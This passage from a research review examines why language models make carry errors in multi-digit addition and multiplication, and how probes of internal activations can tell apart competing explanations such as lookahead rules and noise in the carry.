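This rule also produces a bathtub. In two-number addition, its errors all fall where the potential is between 0.90 and 1.10. Some columns in that range are safe, because a potential of 0.95 can come from digits that add up to 8 plus a carry. The closer the potential is to 1, the more of the columns are ones where the rule has to guess. The table compares the error rates that the two accounts predict for random sums of two long numbers. (Neither study gives these figures, which come from a calculation based on each account.)

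| Potential | One-column lookahead | Noise with s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 2% |
| 0.92 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 26% | 16% |
| 0.98 | 41% | 34% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |

The curves are so similar that a bathtub shape alone is little evidence for noise. Wen and colleagues mention the lookahead explanation but don't test it against the noise explanation.

Their accuracy scores don't answer the question either. With three numbers, one-column lookahead can't determine the carry when the next column's digits add up to 8, 9, 18 or 19. This happens 20% of the time, so guessing in those cases would make about 10% of the digits computed this way wrong. The table shows roughly how many answers should be entirely right at that error rate.

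| Model and length of numbers | One-column lookahead | Noise with s = 0.05 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 10 digits | 40% | 65% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B, 12 digits | 30% | 60% | 56% |

The smaller model is closer to the lookahead prediction and the larger one to the noise prediction.

### What the existing data say

Baeumel and colleagues collected data relevant to this choice. They gave Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B two sets of 100 three-digit sums in which the tens digits add up to 9. In one set, such as 256 + 142, the units digits produce no carry. In the other, such as 246 + 155, they produce a carry that passes through the tens into the hundreds. The table shows how often the models got the hundreds digit right, alongside each account's predictions. The noise account's predictions assume that the units digits were otherwise random.

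| | No carry from the units | Carry from the units |
|---|---|---|
| One-column lookahead | 50% | 50% |
| Noise with s = 0.05 | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 77% |
| Gemma-7B | 86% | 81% |

These were the two hardest of the five sets, but both models still did much better than guessing. A model that ignored the units digits couldn't tell the two sets apart. If it guessed a carry 70% of the time, it would be right on 70% of one set and 30% of the other, and its two scores would add up to about 100% whatever its bias. Mistral's scores add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, so both models must make some use of the units digits.

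The published version of the study calls one-column lookahead an "upper bound" on performance, but these scores contradict that. The noise model fits them better, although its fit to Mistral may be partly luck, since the value of s comes from another model and a harder task. Mistral's 94.6% on random sums suggested that it was right only about half the time when the tens digits add up to 9, which is hard to reconcile with its scores on these two sets.

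A further experiment with Llama-3, which writes three digits per token, doesn't distinguish between the accounts. The model did badly on the thousands digit of sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where the hundreds digits add to 9 and a carry comes from the tens. The potential here is 1.016, so noise would also make errors common.

### A test that would separate the accounts

A cleaner test keeps the next column's digits adding to 9 and changes only the column after it, with zeros beyond. The potential of the thousands column is 0.90 for 3,400 + 2,500 and 0.99 for 3,440 + 2,550. One-column lookahead treats these sums alike, because the hundreds digits are 4 and 5 in both. Under the noise model, the distance to the next whole number shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01, so with s = 0.05 the predicted error rate rises from about 2% (Q(2)) to about 42% (Q(0.2)).

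A difference between the two cases would count against one-column lookahead, but it wouldn't establish the noise model. A model that looks two columns ahead would always get the first sum right and would have to guess on the second. More values of the potential are needed to tell this apart from noise:

| Sum | Potential | One column ahead | Two columns ahead | Noise with s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
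| 3,400 + 2,500 = 5,900 | 0.90 | 50% | 0% | 2% |
| 3,430 + 2,520 = 5,950 | 0.95 | 50% | 0% | 16% |
| 3,440 + 2,550 = 5,990 | 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| 3,450 + 2,550 = 6,000 | 1.00 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

These predictions are calculated from the three accounts, and nobody seems to have published a test of them. A hundred sums of each kind, with varied digits, would be enough to distinguish the accounts. The exact noise percentages may well be wrong, because s comes from sums of three numbers and is probably smaller for sums of two. With s = 0.02, the first two-way comparison would be almost 0% against 31%, which is still easy to distinguish from equal rates.

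Round numbers could be a problem, because a model may have seen 3,450 + 2,550 = 6,000 in training. Adding small units digits avoids this and hardly changes the potential. The answers Baeumel and colleagues already have could provide a first check. In their sums without a carry, the potential ranges from 0.90 to 0.99 depending on the units digits, so sorting the errors by the sum of the units digits would show whether errors become more common as the potential approaches 1.

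### A rule that can pass for noise

Even if errors become more common near whole numbers, something other than the potential may determine which digits are wrong. Kim and No found an example in masked diffusion models (*The Confidence Shortcut*, 2026). These models start with a blank answer and can fill in the digits in any order, usually starting with their most confident predictions. Kim and No trained a small one on sums of two 32-digit numbers and tested it on sums with long runs of columns whose digits add up to 9. Any carry that enters such a run from the right passes through the whole run to the next column on the left.

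With one training method, the model often filled in the digit to the left of the run before any digit in the run itself. In all 751 cases, the digit fitted a rule that adds an incoming carry if the column's own two digits sum to 10 or more, and adds none if they sum to 8 or less. For the digits 5 and 1 with a carry coming in, this rule gives 6 instead of 7. For 9 and 5 without a carry, it gives 5 instead of 4. The incoming carry does not depend on the column's own digits, so the rule got the carry right only by chance. The 441 digits for which it did were correct, and the other 310 were wrong.

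After a run of four or more such columns, the potential is within 0.0001 of a whole number. The noise model predicts off-by-one errors in about half of these cases, and 41% of the digits were wrong, all by one. The rule predicts every one of these errors, but someone who looked only at the potential could easily mistake them for noise.

Kim and No's finding may not carry over to models that write from left to right. The 751 digits also come from one training method, and the same model solved all the test sums when it had to write the units first. But a useful check for ordinary models, based on the rule, is to keep the potential fixed and change the column's own digits. Under the noise model, that should make no difference.

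### Why multiplication doesn't fit

Long multiplication also involves carries, so Bolton and colleagues tested the noise formula on it in October 2026. Their 16,991 multiplications included all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. On these pairs, the best fit for Qwen3.5-2B had s = 0.13 and an R² of −1.74, which means the squared distances between the curve and the data were 2.74 times as large as those for a flat line.

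The formula's best fit can be worse than a flat line because the formula can't produce a flat line. At any modest noise level, it predicts 50% errors at whole numbers and far fewer midway between them, with almost none midway at s = 0.13. But Qwen3.5-2B's errors were spread over the whole range of potentials.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the formula fails because multiplication mixes many partial products. For 99 × 99, the tens column contains 81 + 81 = 162 and the units column 81, so the potential of the hundreds column is 16.2 + 0.81 = 17.01. In a sum of three numbers, the potential is always below 3. The formula assumes the same amount of noise everywhere, which may not be true of a model that has to estimate such large values.

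Wen and colleagues' method of counting errors may also have obscured the curve. They kept only off-by-one errors and stopped at the first wrong digit, while Bolton and colleagues counted wrong digits throughout each answer. The poor fit is good evidence that the addition formula doesn't describe these errors, but weaker evidence that noise plays no part in them.

Carries mattered somewhat, since products without any, such as 40 × 22, came out right more often than products with several, such as 99 × 55. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%.

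### Wrong digits that stay odd or even

Qwen3.5-2B's errors followed the odd-even pattern mentioned earlier. The model got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and 92.7% of these wrong digits had the same parity as the right one. Guessing at random among the wrong digits would give 44.4%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity. For 37 × 48 = 1,776, for example, the model would be far more likely to write 1,756 than 1,766.

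A wrong carry would produce nearly the opposite pattern. An off-by-one error always changes a digit's parity, so at most 7.3% of the wrong tens digits can be off by one. If the model had picked wrong digits at random, 22% would have been off by one, counting 0 and 9 as neighbours.

Errors in the highest columns were closer to the addition pattern, with 64% of wrong digits off by one in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column. Only the largest products reach these columns, so these figures are based on less data. In the thousands column, parity didn't differ significantly from chance.

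In the units column, 89.8% of wrong digits had the same parity as the correct digit. This is less striking than the similar figure for the tens column because the baseline is much higher. A product is odd only if both numbers are odd, so 75% of all products end in an even digit, and the model also wrote even units digits more often than odd ones. Among the products whose units digit it got wrong, the correct digit was even 84.7% of the time.

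Suppose a model's output doesn't depend on the problem, and it writes each even digit 18% of the time and each odd digit 2% of the time. If the right digit is 4, the other even digits have a combined probability of 72% and the odd digits 10%, so a wrong digit will be even in 72 of 82 cases, or 88%. If the right digit is 3, a wrong digit will be odd only 8% of the time. If the right digit is even 84.7% of the time, about 76% of the model's wrong digits would match the right digit's parity without the model using any information about the product.

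Bolton and colleagues did the same calculation with the digits that Qwen3.5-2B wrote, which gives the baseline of 79.1% mentioned earlier. The measured 89.8% is only modestly higher. But in the tens column, 54% of the correct digits are even, and the baseline stays near 44.4%.

The baseline for the units digit may even be too strict. A model that correctly computes the parity from the two numbers will write many even digits as a result, but the baseline counts this as a habit. Looking only at products of two odd numbers would help. If the wrong units digits there were mostly odd, a general preference for even digits couldn't explain that.

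Bolton and colleagues' tests treat wrong digits as independent, which they are not. This should matter little for the tens column alone, because each product has only one tens digit. But the two-digit products include pairs such as 37 × 48 and 48 × 37, which may well fail in the same way. Even if only a tenth of the 3,542 errors counted as separate observations, 92.7% would still be far beyond chance. Dependence matters more when comparing columns, since a wrong hundreds digit could affect the tens digit that follows it.

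### A pattern found only in Qwen models

Bolton and colleagues tested five small models on the same products.

| Model, from most to least accurate | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

Llama and Gemma showed the pattern no more often than expected by chance. Tokenization can't be the whole reason, because Gemma, like Qwen, uses one token per digit. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the two models may be too inaccurate to show the pattern, but low accuracy doesn't always remove it. On products of two three-digit numbers, Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% right, yet 91% of its wrong hundreds digits had the right parity. More accurate Qwen models don't always show a stronger pattern either. Qwen3.5-0.8B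 was the most accurate of the five but kept the parity much less often than Qwen3.5-2B.

Knowing the parity narrows the wrong digit from nine possibilities to four. Noise could produce this pattern too, if it affected a quantity other than the carry. A digit's parity and its remainder after division by 5 together determine the digit. If the correct digit is 7 and a model represents its parity reliably but its remainder only noisily, the model's wrong answers will be 1, 3, 5 or 9. Bolton and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind because earlier studies found that language models represent numbers partly through repeating patterns. They have not yet looked for this mechanism inside the models.

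## What can probes of a model's internal states add to its outputs?

When a model writes 302 for 147 + 255, a carry is missing, but we can't tell why from the answer alone. The model may have worked out the wrong carry and reached 302, or it may have worked out 402 and then written a 3 in place of the 4. To tell these faults apart, researchers look at the model's activations, the numbers the network computes between reading the prompt and producing the next token.

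### How to train and test a probe

Each layer of a transformer updates a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from one of these vectors. To build a probe for the hundreds digit of a sum, a tester runs the model on several hundred sums, saves the vector at the equals sign for each, and labels it with the correct digit. The tester then trains the probe on most of these vectors, without changing the model, and tests it on the rest.

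The simplest probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and rounds. This works badly if the model represents digits on a circle, with 9 next to 0. A circular probe allows for that:

θ = atan2(w₁·x, w₂·x) and digit = 10θ/2π

Here x is the vector, and w₁ and w₂ are two lists of weights. Multiplying x by each list gives the two coordinates of a point in a plane, and θ is that point's angle. A full turn covers the ten digits. Logistic regression learns separate weights for each digit and picks the digit with the highest score. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, can learn more complicated relationships.

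To study errors, one can train two probes on the same vectors, one to read the correct digit and one to read the digit the model writes. If the model wrote 302 when the correct hundreds digit was 4, the first probe should give 4 for that digit and the second should give 3.

### What a plot of principal components shows

Xu and colleagues used plots rather than probes to examine the internal states of their small addition model. They ran it on pairs of numbers with up to four digits and saved the vector at the last input position. They then used principal component analysis to find the three directions in which these vectors varied most, and plotted the vectors along them, colouring each point by the units digit of the true sum. In an untrained model the colours were mixed. They began to separate during training, and each colour had its own region when the model got 100% of unseen three-digit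 sums right.

The separation shows that the units digit can be read from those vectors, even for longer numbers. Comparison with the untrained model shows that the separation came from training. But this model writes the units digit first and chooses it directly from this vector, so any such model that gets the units digit right must separate the vectors in some similar way.

The plot also gives no evidence about truncation, because the true and truncated sums always end in the same digit. Colouring it by the thousands digit of the true sum would be more informative, preferably using internal states from the step where the model writes that digit.

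A plot without a visible pattern would prove little, because three directions can leave out most of the information. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen and colleagues found that the top two components of Qwen3-4B's vectors covered only 18% of the variation. A plot of those two components showed clusters for the digits but not the finer grouping by carry, which other plotting methods revealed.

### Reading the correct digit behind a wrong one

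In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The model added pairs of three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000 and got only 3,329 of 319,972 problems wrong. All but one of these errors had a wrong hundreds digit, so the researchers trained the probes to read that digit. They trained separate probes at each of the model's 26 layers, using 560 sums for training and another 240 for testing. The model had answered about half of these 800 sums incorrectly.

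In the last few layers, the circular, logistic and MLP probes read the digit the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy and the correct digit with over 90%. The simple linear probe failed at every layer. Half of the test set was errors, so a probe that read only the digit the model was about to write would have found the correct digit half the time. A probe with 90% accuracy must find the correct digit in at least 80% of the errors. The results were similar for Phi-3, a Microsoft model that splits numbers into tokens differently.

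Sun and colleagues also trained detectors to predict whether the model's digit would be right. Most were over 90% accurate, and the best reached about 95%. Detectors trained only on plain sums were still about 85% accurate on sums within word problems.

These accuracies depend on the even mix of right and wrong answers. Only 1% of all Gemma's sums are wrong, so a detector that was right 95% of the time on both right and wrong answers would raise about five false alarms for every real error.

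The mix may also explain why the correct digit was so easy to read. Suppose the model's vector lies between the regions for 3 and 4, slightly on the side of 3. The model writes 3, but a probe could learn that such borderline vectors usually belong to sums whose correct digit is 4. Now suppose that 3,000 of Gemma's 316,643 correct sums have borderline vectors that look like those of the errors. A test set with 400 errors and 400 correct sums would contain only about four of those 3,000, so changing every borderline digit would be right about 99% of the time on the test set, but only 53% of the time over all sums. Sun and colleagues think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result, and don't claim that the model holds a clean copy of the correct answer.

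### Is the probe doing the arithmetic?

A probe could also find the correct digit by reading the two input numbers from the vector and adding them itself. Sun and colleagues checked this by training MLP probes to read the input digits at layer 5. These probes read each digit with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes couldn't find the correct sum until much later layers. If the probes were adding the inputs themselves, they should have found the sum at layer 5 too.

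This is decent evidence, especially since 560 examples is a small number for learning addition. But the later layers may hold the inputs in a form that is easier to add, or hold the column sums and carries separately, so that the probe only has to combine them.

A control task tests this more directly. It gives the same kind of probe a label that is about as hard to calculate from the inputs but that the model doesn't need for its answer. For 147 + 255, the label could be 6, the hundreds digit of 147 + 552 = 699, where the second number's digits are reversed. If a probe learns this label as well as it learns the 4 of 402, the probe is probably doing the arithmetic. If it learns this label much less well, the model has probably done most of the arithmetic. Assigning labels to the sums at random tests instead whether the probe has memorized its training examples.

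### Scoring the errors separately

Wen and colleagues probed Qwen3-4B on their three-number sums, using vectors from the last layer at the fifth digit of the answer. They balanced the data separately for each quantity.

| Quantity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | 98.81% |
| Last digit of the column's sum, without the carry | 98.60% |
| Carry into the column | 96.84% |
| Correct digit | 94.85% |
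| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.08% |
| Whether the model's digit is right | 82.41% |

Most of the model's digits are right, and on those a probe can score well just by reading what the model is about to write. The 94.85% for the correct digit therefore doesn't show that the model nearly always has the right answer available. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues trained an MLP probe to read the correct digit at every position and replaced the model's digits with the probe's. This kept 97.65% of the correct digits but repaired only 31.73% of the wrong ones.

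The same problem affects other explanations of a model's internals. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits, which are small parts of a network meant to account for its behaviour on a task. On a task where GPT-2 small must name the person who receives an object, several circuits reproduced 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. In one test set, only 225 of 26,000 answers were wrong, so a circuit that reproduced none of the errors could still agree with the model 99.1% of the time. Adding back some of the omitted parts of the network raised one circuit's agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and hardly changed its agreement on correct answers.

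Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two rates separately and counting an error as reproduced only if the wrong answer is identical. When they compared errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by an equally narrow margin, some of the gaps shrank. For sums, a probe that fails on wrong digits may fail just as often on right digits that the model nearly got wrong, which would mean that close decisions in general are hard to probe.

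### Is the carry at fault?

To repair errors, Wen and colleagues used one probe to read the last digit of the column's sum and another to estimate the carry potential. If the model's digit doesn't fit these readings, they replace it. Suppose the column's digits add up to 13 and the estimated potential is 1.62. The carry should be 1 and the digit 3 + 1 = 4, so if the model wrote 5, they change it to 4. They also allow for an error of 0.1 in the estimate, so if it is 1.96, the carry could be 1 or 2, and they leave a 5 unchanged.

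This raised the share of correct digits from 86.26% to 89.56%, and of fully correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. It corrected 30.46% of the wrong digits and kept 98.13% of the right ones. Replacing digits with those from the correct-digit probe did almost as well on Qwen3-4B (89.13%) and better on the larger Qwen3-8B, so the gain doesn't depend on treating the carry separately.

At the fifth position, the method repaired 15% of the wrong digits that were off by one and 25% of the other wrong digits. Wen and colleagues say that the method mainly repairs errors caused by a wrong carry, since 96 of the 108 digits it repaired there were off by one, but most of the wrong digits there were off by one to begin with.

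They then replaced each probe's reading with the true value, without the allowance of 0.1. In this version, the method always writes the sum of the two readings, so when one reading is true, any mistake must come from the other.

| Column sum | Carry | Right digits kept | Wrong digits repaired | All digits correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From probe | From probe | 93.9% | 42.3% | 86.7% |
| From probe | True | 99.0% | 69.3% | 96.0% |
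| True | From probe | 94.6% | 65.4% | 90.5% |

Supplying the true carry helps more than supplying the true column sum, and Wen and colleagues conclude that the noisy carry is the main bottleneck. But most of the difference comes from digits that the model already had right. On the wrong digits, which matter for finding the fault, the two repair rates are nearly equal. Some of the apparent noise in the carry may also come from the carry probe, whose estimates gave the right carry 92.08% of the time in the earlier test. A probe trained directly on the carry reached 96.84% at the same position.

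The table also gives a rough answer to the question about 302. For at most 42% of the wrong digits, the probes read both the column sum and the carry correctly, so the model seems to have had what it needed and still wrote the wrong digit. For at least 27%, only the column sum was readable, which fits a wrong carry. For at least 23%, only the carry was readable. (These are limits because two wrong readings can cancel out.)

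The errors in the last group may not be mistakes in adding the column. A vector between two digits can be hard to interpret, because a 5 fits a column sum of 3 with a carry of 2 as well as a column sum of 4 with a carry of 1. In a separate test on a set that was half errors, a probe for the full column sum was right 89.35% of the time, so it was right on at least 78.7% of the errors. The best evidence that carries cause most of the errors still comes from the outputs, where 93% of the wrong digits at that position were off by one.

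### A readable number that the model doesn't use

Even a perfect probe shows only that a quantity is present. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a case where models have the right sum but don't use it to check an answer. They asked four small models to judge whether worked solutions to short word problems were valid. The models often noticed the mistake when a solution said that 5 + 8 = 16 and then that Jane has 13 apples, but mostly missed it when the solution gave 16 both times. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged only 12.4% of such cases correctly, although all four models always got sums like 5 + 8 right when asked to complete them.

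The models mostly checked whether the two numbers matched. Certain attention heads in the lower and middle layers compared the two numbers' digits. A linear probe could read the correct sum only in higher layers, after this comparison.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation in Qwen2.5-1.5B by copying the activation vector from layer 22, where the sum is readable, and adding it to the vector at layer 1. Accuracy on solutions that contain the same wrong number twice rose by about 81 points. To count as correct, the model had to reject the wrong solution and accept a correct one. If the researchers made the same change for both solutions, the gain couldn't have come from merely pushing the model towards "invalid".

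The experiment shows that a probe can read a result from a model's internal states even when that result doesn't affect what the model writes. It doesn't show that a model that writes 302 has 402 stored somewhere, because the models were judging solutions in the prompt, not writing wrong sums themselves, and the sums were very easy.

One could replace only the part of the vector that a carry probe reads. If a model correctly answers 402 to 147 + 255, replacing that part with its value from a sum that has no carry into the hundreds should change the first digit to 3. If the digit stays the same, the model isn't using what the probe reads.

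Wen and colleagues tried something similar on sums where the column's digits add up to a number ending in 3. The answer's digit in that column should be 4 with a carry of 1 and 5 with a carry of 2. They took the direction from the average vector for a carry of 1 to the average for a carry of 2, and pushed four individual vectors along it until the digit changed.

| Model's digit | Correct digit | Carry potential | Push that changes the digit |
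|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.36 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.96 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.00 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.62 | +0.5 |

The two errors needed smaller pushes than the two correct digits, as one would expect if errors lie near a boundary. But four examples are very few, and the chosen direction leads both from a carry of 1 to a carry of 2 and from vectors that produce a 4 to vectors that produce a 5. In the last layer, where only the choice of token remains, a push towards 5 would work even if the direction had nothing to do with carries.

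Pushing along the same direction in a different column would separate these explanations. If the column's digits add up to a number ending in 6 and the carry into it is 1, the model should write 7. The push should turn the 7 into an 8 if it adds a carry, but not if it only favours 5 over 4.

### When activations change the verdict

For the models that truncate, the outputs are enough to show that the errors are systematic. The truncation rule predicts the wrong answers on millions of pairs, and changing the thousands digits of the inputs is an intervention that tests whether those digits affect the answer. A probe could show whether the digits disappear in an early layer or remain readable without affecting the answer, but the errors would be systematic either way.

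Activations are more useful when the outputs fit no apparent rule. Suppose a model's wrong answers look arbitrary, but a detector trained on its activations predicts which new sums the model will get wrong. If decoding is greedy, the activations depend only on the prompt, so something about the sums must affect when errors occur, and it would be premature to call the errors random. The detector's weights aren't a stated rule, though, so someone would still have to find what the flagged sums have in common, such as a carry potential close to a whole number, and test that on new sums using outputs alone.

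A failed detector is much weaker evidence, because another probe or another layer might have worked. In Qwen3-4B, for example, the correct digit is almost unreadable before layer 24.

Activations are also needed to tell whether a model reaches the right digit and then loses it. In Qwen3-4B, probes can read the digits from layer 24 onwards, but applying the model's own final step to the activations reveals little until layer 30. Consider sums where the correct digit is 4 but the model writes 3. If a probe that passed a control task read a 4 at layer 24, and changing that reading changed the answer, the fault would lie in the later layers. If the probe already read a 3, the model would have gone wrong earlier. The outputs would be the same in both cases, but a repair would have to target different layers.
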